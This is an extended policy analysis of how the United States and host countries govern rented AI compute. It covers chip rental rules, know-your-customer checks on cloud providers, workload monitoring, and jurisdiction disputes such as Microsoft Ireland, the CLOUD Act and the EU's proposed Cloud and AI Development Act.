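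Renting chips differs from owning them in two ways. A weapon that has to work without a network needs its own chip, and an operator can cut off a renter at any time, whereas a chip in a Shenzhen data center is hard to recover. But the ability to cut off access does little to control training, because the customer keeps the model after the contract ends, and a government that cuts off access in month four can't stop a run that finished in month three. The argument from consistency is therefore strong for training and weaker for running models, where the customer needs the chips for as long as it has users.

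Opponents reply that imposing cloud controls would reduce US leverage. In Tan's account of this view, the controls could quickly reduce China's AI capacity in a crisis, but the government can use them only once, and using them early gives China more reason to build its own chips. Supporters argue that leaving access open reduces US leverage, because China has less need to bargain for chip licences while its companies can rent better chips elsewhere.

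The claim that the United States can use the rule as leverage only once seems wrong. It imposed the Affiliates Rule and then suspended it as part of a truce with China, so it can trade a control away after adopting it. BIS can also grant or refuse rental licences case by case, which gives it something to bargain with each time. The argument that the rule encourages China to make its own chips is better, because a factory built in response will still be there if BIS repeals the rule. But China was already telling its technology companies to use more domestic chips, so it is hard to know how much difference the rule makes. China might also retaliate, as it did over the Affiliates Rule.

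Another objection is that the United States would lose intelligence, because a Chinese developer using an American cloud might reveal how far its models have progressed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan writes that they technically could.

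This is a better argument against the Remote Access Security Act than against the November rule. If Tan is right that Chinese companies avoid US data centers because of American surveillance, the November rule disproportionately restricts the rentals that the United States learns least about, especially when the operator isn't American either. The rule may push some customers toward US data centers, where the government can see more. Restricting rentals there as well would end that benefit. Outsiders can't judge whether the intelligence is worth allowing the training, because the agencies that know what they have learned from cloud providers don't publish it.

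The rule may also push data centers toward Chinese chips. An operator in Southeast Asia has to investigate its customers, risk its future supply and perhaps turn away business because its chips are American. Tan notes that the region's market for rented data center space may grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so many future chip orders are at stake. The immediate danger is small, because Chinese suppliers are very short of chips to export. But operators plan beyond the current shortage, and many of their contracts with Chinese customers last five to seven years.

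The country licence seems more likely than the customer test to have this effect. Once an operator has confirmed that it has no Chinese customers, it can ignore the restriction on renting. But a Malaysian operator needs a licence for every shipment of advanced American chips, whoever its customers are.

The hardest objection to answer is that BIS can't do all this work. Tan cites Government Accountability Office findings that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. It now also has to license shipments to five more countries and rentals at any data center outside the United States, and a customer's ownership can change faster than a chip's location. Tan suggested reviewing licenses only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. To catch only clusters that can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, BIS would have to raise its threshold about 43-fold, to roughly 14,000 B200s.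 That would eliminate most of the applications, but it would also exempt the 2,300-chip rental.

BIS has kept the threshold low and told data centers, foundries and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. Cloud companies will therefore do much of the checking. Some of them have operated for nearly two decades under an official opinion that they don't need to ask where a customer comes from.

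## Know-your-customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have long had to identify their customers, keep records of their transactions and turn some of them away. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would similarly require companies that rent out computing power to identify each customer and its owners. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that "compute providers", the companies that supply AI developers with processing power, should act as intermediaries between the developers and the government.

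### Four jobs for a provider

Under the proposal, cloud providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect the models and data on their machines from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about who used how much compute and give it to the government when the law requires. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their activity matches what they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off the compute of customers who break the rules.

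Cloud providers already keep usage records for billing, and they can close an account at any time. Heim and colleagues think a good provider's security, combined with the customer's own, is enough to protect against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against government hackers. Verification is harder because providers normally can't look at a customer's code or data.

A provider could also act before a training run starts. If the law required developers to notify the government of large runs, the provider could withhold the cluster until the customer proved it had given notice. A host country could in principle run the same check at the data center, but its officials would first have to learn about the order, which the provider would already know about from signing the contract.

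The proposal would also give the government fewer companies to supervise, because one provider serves many developers and few companies can host a frontier training run. It is more precise than blocking a shipment of chips, since a provider can refuse one customer and serve another with the same chips.

Using cloud providers as intermediaries doesn't settle which government should instruct an American cloud company operating in Malaysia. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt similar know-your-customer schemes, since developers could otherwise move to providers with laxer rules, but they leave the legal details to later research.

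### A check on one order

Suppose the Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary asks an American cloud company for 4,000 H100s in Malaysia for 90 days. That is enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the earlier assumptions about speed. No single US rule requires all of the steps below. The details on identity, individual owners and refusal come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*.

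1. Identity: the provider collects the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and verifies who it is. It finds a genuine Singapore company.
2. Beneficial owner: the provider looks for any individual who owns at least 25% of the customer or has "substantial control" over it. If the Chinese group has many small shareholders, nobody may own 25%, and the provider may learn only the name of a manager.
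3. Ultimate parent: the provider follows the chain of companies upward and finds the Chinese group.
4. Compute ordered: the 4,000 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 63 million, more than five times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.
5. Stated use: the customer declares that it will train a language model. The provider can later compare this with how the customer uses the chips.
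6. Reporting threshold: the provider works out whether the order could support a run that it must report. This one could pass 10²⁵ FLOP but not 10²⁶.
7. Refusal: if the provider can't verify the customer, or the rental needs a licence that nobody has, it refuses the order. For an existing customer, it may allow limited access while it investigates, or close the account.

The checks on identity, owners and the parent company depend on the customer's nationality. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have collected basic details from all customers but verified only foreign customers and foreign owners. Identifying a customer's individual owners does not replace identifying its parent company, which is what matters under the export rules.

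Under BIS's 2024 proposal, whether a provider had to run the check depended on its nationality. The proposal would have covered American providers and, through their contracts, foreign resellers of their services. It would not have covered the Singapore operator in the original Malaysian example. BIS also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, after companies argued that including them would go beyond the president's order. An American cloud company could therefore have served the customer through a Singapore subsidiary without a check, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

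The amount of compute and its stated use don't depend on anyone's nationality. The data center's location matters mainly to the final decision. Under the November 2026 rule, this rental needs a licence in Malaysia but generally wouldn't need one in Ohio. Local privacy law may also limit what the provider can collect and send to Washington.

### From the 2021 order to the January 2026 rule

President Trump signed the first US order on the subject, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. It dealt with hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could obtain the records. The order directed the Commerce Department to require American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify the identity of their foreign customers. These providers rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their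 own software.

The department published its proposal three years later. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had added large AI training runs and foreign resellers to what the rules had to cover. Each provider would have had to write its own identification programme to give it a "reasonable belief" about who its foreign customers were. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certify its programme to the department every year.

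An American provider would also have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that it knew could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed the existence of the training run. BIS had not yet set the technical conditions, such as the amount of training compute, so a provider couldn't tell from the proposal exactly which runs to report.

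This duty to report was much weaker than a licence requirement. A Chinese company could still have trained its model in Virginia, but the US government would have known about it. That knowledge would have been useful because the rule covered data centers in the United States, where export controls on chip use are weakest.

The 2024 proposal doesn't seem to have become a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, and with it the stated basis for the AI reports and the checks by foreign resellers. His own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained in effect. A year after the revocation, Congressman Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), that would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require such checks. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the 2024 proposal were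 in force.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed know-your-customer (KYC) conditions on chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must send BIS the buyer's description of its KYC procedures and a list of intended remote users with a location or ultimate parent company in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

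If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't give military users, weapons programmes or companies on the Entity List remote access to the chips or to an algorithm trained on them. The exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. BIS thus tries to use one export licence to control the chips, their users and the resulting models.

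These conditions will be hard to enforce. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the US think tank IST, points out that shell companies can hide the real user and that the line between civilian and military work in China is often unclear. The company doing the checks is also in China, where US officials can't inspect it without permission. And the list covers *intended* users, but a cloud company's customers change all the time.

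The rule also reverses the usual preference for keeping chips out of China. BIS reviews a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the chips are for a data center in Shanghai, but applies a presumption of denial if they are for one in Malaysia.

### The Cloud Security Act

A cloud provider that suspects a customer may hesitate to tell the government. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), current law generally prohibits providers from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers with ties to US adversaries.

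Moolenaar said in the same announcement that the bill "will require" cloud companies to verify their users' identity, but the announcement's description of the bill mentions only voluntary reporting. The bill's official title, as given in *H.R. 9546 (119th)* on the legislation tracker PolicySoup, refers to "exceptions for notifications", which also suggests that the bill permits notifications rather than requiring them. PolicySoup lists the bill as referred to the House Judiciary Committee.

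The bill would help a provider that has noticed something suspicious and wants to report it, but it gives other providers no reason to look. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the order for 4,000 H100s is worth about $17 million. A provider that asks few questions can keep that revenue without lying. Voluntary reporting would work better alongside a duty to check customers, like the one in Gottheimer's January draft.

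### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of several others to find out what data the providers collect. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who is renting | False details |
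| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most training the customer could have done | Very difficult with a single provider |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | Change the workload, probably making it slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The type of work, more precisely | Change the workload, probably making it slower |
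| Code, training data and model settings | Normally no | What the customer is building | No need to |

The billing records show only how much training was possible. The customer in the example could have used its 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train one large model, to train a dozen models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, or to answer questions with a model it trained elsewhere.

The pattern of activity helps a cloud provider distinguish a frontier training run from a chatbot service. In a frontier training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate, the servers exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to or from the internet. A chatbot's traffic rises and falls with its users. A provider that measures this activity can therefore guess what the chips are doing better than an inspector looking at the racks. Distinguishing a frontier run from the training of a large recommender system would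 probably be harder, because both are training.

It is less clear how reliable the guesses would be. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 study whose classifiers reached 95% accuracy in telling apart ten types of model, using data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. They warn that in most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, and that real customers' work would be more varied. Recognising a type of model is also a different task from recognising a frontier run, especially one that somebody is trying to disguise.

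Even a 5% error rate could be too high. Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and gets 5% of each kind wrong. It correctly flags 19 frontier runs but also flags about 500 other jobs, so fewer than one flag in 25 is correct. If it first uses billing records to exclude every customer without enough chips for a frontier run, and 100 jobs remain, it flags the same 19 runs and only four other jobs. Most of the improvement comes from the billing records, which are the hardest data to fake.

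Heim and colleagues recommend combining the methods. A provider would identify which of its clusters could train a frontier model, collect examples of the different jobs run on them, and test a classifier. It would then verify the customers who rent those clusters, ask what they plan to do, compare their answers with the classifier's results, and investigate doubtful cases.

Privacy rules, contracts and encryption limit what even a willing provider can learn about its customers. Many developers wouldn't trust a provider with valuable models if it could inspect their code and data. Confidential computing, which protects data from the provider even while the chip is processing it, could hide more. With further development, it could also let a customer prove one fact, such as which data it used for training, without revealing the rest.

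Privacy laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals, so they are less of an obstacle to checks on a large AI company than to checks on its beneficial owners, who are individuals. Broader monitoring would affect many more people. Tang and Tran write that to catch customers who split orders among accounts or providers, cloud companies might have to compare payments, identities and access times, including those of ordinary researchers and start-ups.

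### Front companies and resellers

The Singapore subsidiary in the example is easy to trace because it discloses its parent company. A front company with a nominee shareholder could give a true name, a real address and a working bank account while concealing who will use the chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that actors with links to China have hidden behind intermediaries to use cloud services.

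The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, made much the same objection to the 2024 proposal. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) shared the government's aim but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The objection is strong in the case of hackers, who may need only one cheap server for a few days and can give a false identity. But a frontier developer has to rent thousands of chips for weeks and pay millions of dollars, which gives a provider more to investigate.

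Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners. A $20,000 report would add about 0.1% to the price of the $17 million order. Providers would still miss some front companies, as banks do, but a convincing one would cost more to maintain.

A reseller adds another company between the provider and the user. Under the 2024 proposal, an American provider could work only with foreign resellers whose identity checks met the same standard. It would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the checks were inadequate. The provider relies partly on the reseller's honesty, but it can see from its own records if one reseller's account keeps 4,000 chips busy for three months, and can ask who the user is.

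### Landlords and private clusters

Some data center operators lease only space and power. YTL, for example, owned a hall where Speedmatrix reportedly ran its own chips for Alibaba. Such a landlord knows its tenant and the tenant's electricity use, but may know nothing about the tenant's customers. The 2024 proposal would apparently not have covered this kind of lease, because it applied to services in which the customer doesn't control the hardware.

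The obvious solution is to put the main duty on the tenant, which is the actual cloud provider. The landlord can still check who the tenant is and enforce a decision made by someone else. Malaysia's investment authority was relying on landlords for this when it prepared to warn operators against leasing space to the blacklisted companies, although the landlords might not have known what the chips were computing.

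A company that trains models on its own cluster has no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would treat it as a compute provider, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling the work internal. The rules would then cover the company, but it would be reporting on itself. Some outside providers have a similar conflict of interest because of their close commercial ties to the developers they would supervise. In both cases, a government would want an independent auditor or its own inspector, and an inspector needs access to the site.

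### The cost of checking

BIS estimated in 2024 that verifying a new account would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39, but 20 minutes would not be enough to identify a well-disguised front company. Its estimates of the total annual cost ranged from $78,000 to $72 million, partly because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. BIS got the higher number of companies by assuming that every American telecom reseller also sells cloud services. But even in its high cost estimate, it assumed only 1,000 relevant new accounts per company each year, which is surely too few for the largest cloud companies.

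The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on businesses, users' privacy and ultimately US national security. Earlier commenters warned that foreign customers might switch to non-American providers. Both problems would be smaller if only customers with enough compute for a frontier training run had to go through the full check. Exempting smaller accounts would mostly work for overseeing frontier AI, though not for stopping hackers, who can use small accounts.

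Customers would also have less reason to leave if foreign providers had to make the same checks. Experts Tang and Tran consulted thought this "quite doable" for data centers abroad, because the United States can attach the conditions to the chips it exports. The due diligence that BIS expects of foreign operators under the November 2026 rule already works somewhat like this, even in host countries that have never asked for it.

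## Host countries' objections and cloud jurisdiction disputes

Host countries have reason to resent foreign checks that make an operator in Johor answer to an agency in Washington. The data center uses their land, power and water, and their hospitals and tax offices may depend on it. Residents who dislike what happens there can vote out their own government but have no say over a foreign one. Host countries can therefore argue that their own law should govern the data center, and that a foreign order should have no force there unless they agree to it.

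Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, distinguish several meanings of sovereignty, including domestic sovereignty, which is a state's effective control over what happens within its borders, and Westphalian sovereignty, which is the exclusion of outside powers from authority there. A government that can inspect and close any data center on its territory has domestic sovereignty, but it lacks Westphalian sovereignty if the operator also takes orders from abroad.

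Yew and colleagues compare AI with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East, where foreign companies obtained exclusive rights to land and gained powers that rivalled the state's. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to take a resource, whereas AI companies offer one. But a data center built for foreign customers is closer to the oil case. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes American and Chinese technology companies as "hungry for land, electricity" and a foothold in South-east Asian markets.

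Data centers can place a very large burden on the host country's electricity supply. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said the country's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That figure seems to include unfinished projects that have been approved, but it is in the same range as the peak demand of all electricity users in peninsular Malaysia.

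The argument that a data center serves the host country's public is weaker. A former project manager told Mustaffa that operators in the region may have reserved half of their future power for Chinese clients. A cluster in Johor that trains a Chinese company's model mostly serves people elsewhere, and any harm from the model could also occur elsewhere. Other governments therefore have some claim to a say over the cluster, much as a downstream country does over a dam.

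### Southeast Asian reactions to the November 2026 rule

Malaysia's government has neither rejected the rule nor fully accepted it. On 18 November the trade minister said his ministry would notify the 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). When the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to serve the seven blacklisted companies, it said Malaysia would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls.

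Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, saying that his country was siding with neither the United States nor China and that he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). He said Malaysia was "getting smart as a business" and that foreign investors who wanted its help in protecting their supply chains would have to pay for it.

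Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He said it would not accept any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He compared the American condition to that of a Saudi oil investor who wants the oil sent home for processing.

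Anwar's position is close to nationality jurisdiction, in which Washington may bind American companies in Malaysia but nobody else. It doesn't fully address the November rule, which concerns chips shipped to Malaysia and rentals to Chinese companies. The rule conflicts with his position in at least one respect, because it can require a Malaysian company to get an American licence before it takes on a Chinese customer. He didn't say whether Malaysia would resist that requirement. Ariffin (2026) reported the same day in *US chip curbs* that Malaysia wanted further clarification from Washington before implementing the controls.

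Malaysia's caution is understandable because the government has a lot to lose by offending either the United States or China. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all sectors, American investors contributed about RM60 billion and Chinese investors about RM38 billion. On 6 December, The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that Anwar had told two ministers to meet chip makers because tens of thousands of jobs could be at stake.

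Neighboring governments also avoided a confrontation. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to violate other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). But its prime minister called American claims that Singapore had excess capacity "misguided and wrong". Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centers, saying "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment". Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects.

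Indonesia had already shown how a host country can help without giving up its authority. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested and Indonesia could have refused. According to Ang, they found unused server racks with the AI chips missing, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. An American order to the company would probably not have produced this evidence, since the company could have answered with a false inventory.

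In May, Tan expected stronger objections to cloud controls, because host countries would lose revenue and relationships and the controls would extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. The public reaction has been mild, but that doesn't show he was wrong about the resentment. The host governments all want American chips, and operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, so the first hard cases haven't come up yet.

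### Europe as a customer

European governments worry more about depending on American providers than about losing Chinese customers. Their ministries, hospitals and schools run on American clouds, so their claim that the infrastructure serves the public is much stronger than Malaysia's. In November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron called for a European preference in public procurement and complained that the EU had "a non-European preference de facto", as quoted by CSET.

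A provider's home government could use its authority over the provider to read a foreign customer's data or to stop the service. In either case, the host country's protection depends on which government the operator obeys when the two disagree. American courts spent more than four years on a version of this question in a case about one customer's emails.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but not the emails, which it kept in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails without anyone entering the Irish data center.

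Two lower courts agreed with the government. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016 because Congress had given no sign in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 that such warrants applied abroad, and because the invasion of the customer's privacy would occur in Dublin. Ireland told the courts it would consider a request under its legal assistance treaty with the United States. Prosecutors wanted to avoid the treaty process, which often takes months.

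Tying warrants to where data was stored had odd results for emails. Microsoft chose a data center based on the country a customer gave when signing up, without checking it, so a suspect in Chicago could put his emails beyond the reach of an American warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. Google's system automatically split files into pieces and moved them between countries. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to comply with similar warrants, partly because the location of its data could change from one day to the next.

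Congress settled the matter in the CLOUD Act, which President Trump signed in March 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's case. The Court then dismissed the case as moot. The Act requires a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A company has possession or custody of data on its own servers, and control of data it can obtain from someone else, such as a subsidiary. To determine control, courts look at whether the company has a legal right to the data, and some also consider whether it could get the data in practice.

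The CLOUD Act covers any provider subject to the jurisdiction of American courts, which can include a foreign company with enough business in the United States. Prosecutors still need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of stored files, and the Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt files it can't read.

A provider can ask the court to cancel or change an American order for a customer's data if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The British agreement took effect in 2022 and the Australian one in 2024. For other countries, a provider has to rely on the courts' general willingness to weigh foreign interests, but American courts have long held that a foreign ban on disclosure doesn't automatically excuse a company from obeying their orders.

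If American prosecutors investigating a customer in Malaysia served a warrant on an American cloud company with a cluster in Johor, the company would have to hand over the customer's records and any model stored there. A Singaporean company running the same cluster could ignore the warrant unless it had substantial business in the United States.

### European and Chinese rules on foreign orders

European law can forbid a company from handing over data that an American court has ordered it to produce. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although a company may sometimes find another legal ground for the transfer. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $11 billion for Microsoft, based on its revenue of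 about $282 billion in the year to June 2025. Regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The EU's Data Act matters more for AI because it covers non-personal data, and model weights, chip logs and training settings are mostly non-personal. Since September 2025 it has required cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with European or national law. An American provider that received a warrant for a model stored in Frankfurt could therefore face conflicting duties even if no individual's privacy was at stake.

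The EU doesn't apply the principle of location consistently. Since August 2026, its e-evidence regulation has let authorities in one member state order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce electronic evidence, wherever the provider stores it. The EU's safeguards differ from those of the United States, but it can't easily argue that the server's location is decisive.

China makes similar claims. Its National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, while its Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's approval. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally stops American providers from giving the content of messages directly to foreign governments. All three powers thus use legal control to obtain data abroad and location to protect data at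 home. Malaysia could also protect data stored on its territory, but it has few global cloud companies through which to obtain data abroad.

### Disputes over access and cut-offs

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's approval. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. Microsoft said it challenges requests without a sound legal basis and tries to redirect them to the customer. Carniaux's answer only restated what had been American law since 2018, but critics took it as an admission.

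Losing a service can be a more immediate problem than losing secrecy. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official". Both reports can be true if only Khan lost service, though Microsoft's wording leaves unclear who disconnected him.

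On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, saying that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for, and that neither Indian nor American law required this. Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service going. It restored the service by 30 July, and Nayara dropped the case. Neither India, the host country, nor the United States, Microsoft's home country, had issued an order against Nayara, but Microsoft has large operations in the EU.

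An older case shows what can happen when a host country forbids a company to obey another country's law. The EU prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Iran. In November 2018, days after the United States reimposed the sanctions, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank. Its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that the prohibition applied, and that if the evidence suggested Telekom had acted because of the sanctions, Telekom would have to prove otherwise. But before reinstating the contracts, the German court also had to consider how much Telekom could lose in the United States.

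When two governments make conflicting demands, an operator will usually obey the one that can harm it more, which depends only partly on where the data center is. Telekom, a German company serving a customer in Germany, still gave more weight to an American penalty than to a European prohibition. For a Malaysian operator with no American assets, the main threat from the United States would be the loss of future chips.

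### Sovereign clouds

Customers who fear foreign orders can ask for a cloud that limits the reach of those orders. Forming a local subsidiary is the easiest step but changes the least, because the parent company can normally direct the subsidiary. Stanford HAI describes stronger designs that American providers now sell, some run by local partners. The table adds the local subsidiary to these designs and shows what the American government could still do under each, assuming a locally owned operator has no significant business in the United States.

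| Design | Example | Could it obtain the data? | Could it stop the service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local subsidiary of an American provider | An ordinary foreign branch of a US cloud | Yes, if the parent can get it | Yes, through the parent |
| American-run cloud with keys held by the customer | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Account records and encrypted files | Yes, through the provider |
| American-owned cloud with local staff and separate systems | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Possibly, through the parent | Possibly, though local staff might refuse |
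| Locally owned cloud that uses American software | S3NS and Bleu in France | Not by an order to the operator | Only by cutting off software and support |
| Disconnected cloud with local staff | Google Distributed Cloud | Not remotely | Not at once, but updates and repairs could end |

If the customer keeps the encryption keys, a provider that receives a warrant can hand over only files it can't read. But the provider can still cut the customer off by closing the account. Keeping the keys also protects stored files better than training data, because a chip has to decrypt data before it can train on it. Confidential computing could protect the data during training.

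Amazon owns its European cloud through German subsidiaries, but only staff who live in the EU run it. If a court in Seattle ordered Amazon to shut it down, employees in Germany would have to carry out the order, and they might face German penalties for doing so. Stanford HAI considers relying on EU-resident staff a narrower legal protection than local ownership, which seems right because Amazon can still replace a subsidiary's directors.

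S3NS and Bleu also change who owns the cloud provider. The French defence group Thales holds a majority of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, and French companies own Bleu, which runs on Microsoft's. An American warrant would have to go to Google or Microsoft, and neither should have the data. The United States could still forbid both companies to supply updates, and a cloud without security updates becomes unsafe fairly quickly.

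Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Stanford HAI points out that by promising this, the companies implicitly admit that such an order could bind them. The promise may still be useful, because a court case gives customers time to move their data elsewhere.

The United States can stop the supply of new chips under every design in the table. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia promises governments that local telecom companies will run their "AI factories" and that the work will be outside foreign authorities' legal reach. That may be largely true of the data, but American export controls still apply to the chips. These controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, which needed Nvidia chips.

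These designs also limit what the host country can see. If a cloud keeps out the American government by hiding the customer's work from the operator, it hides that work from the Malaysian or French government too. A host that wanted to know about large training runs would have to get the information from the customer, who may be abroad.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission wants to turn these designs into official grades through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which it proposed on 3 June 2026. Nine days later, the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model made the idea more urgent, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. The Act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliament last updated its briefing for members, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments must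 both approve the Act before it becomes law.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. Level 2 would still allow some "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American providers, according to Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). According to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, at level 3 staff would generally have to be EU citizens, and no foreign country or company could control the provider. The Commission could make exceptions for providers from approved "associated" countries. Level 4 has no such exception and would also require the provider to have effective control over all of its software.

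A country would have to meet several conditions to qualify for that exception. The EU must have recognised its data protection as adequate, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The country must also be unable to compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services, as Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports. This condition closely matches the issue in the dispute over Khan's email. The United States would struggle to meet it, since its sanctions law lets the president forbid American companies to serve a named customer.

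The proposal has critics on both sides. Writing for a technology industry association, Peters (2026) calls it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Open Future thinks it would mostly preserve the status quo, because about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. It also objects that the assessment covers dependence on foreign software but not hardware.

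Leaving out hardware is a serious gap for AI, because a level 4 cloud could have European owners, staff and software and still run entirely on chips that need an American licence. The levels also apply to what public bodies buy, so they would not determine whose orders about a training run a private developer in Frankfurt should obey.

### From emails to training runs

These disputes all concern data or everyday services, so they are only partial precedents for AI oversight. They are most useful for orders to *report* a training run, since the "possession, custody, or control" standard would cover an operator's customer and billing records in any country. But the CLOUD Act doesn't provide a legal basis for such orders, because it helps prosecutors investigate crimes, and training a large model isn't a crime. A government that wanted regular reports would need a separate rule, such as the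 one the United States proposed in 2024 but never finalized.

The arguments for treating the location of emails as arbitrary mostly don't apply to training. A customer can't move ten thousand chips to Ireland by selecting an option on a form, and a cluster that draws several megawatts doesn't move between countries overnight. Malaysia therefore has a better claim to decide about a training run in Johor than Ireland had to decide about a stranger's emails. But the American government's practical argument still applies, because a cloud company in Seattle can remotely shut down a customer's servers in Johor, just as Microsoft could retrieve emails from Dublin without sending anyone there.

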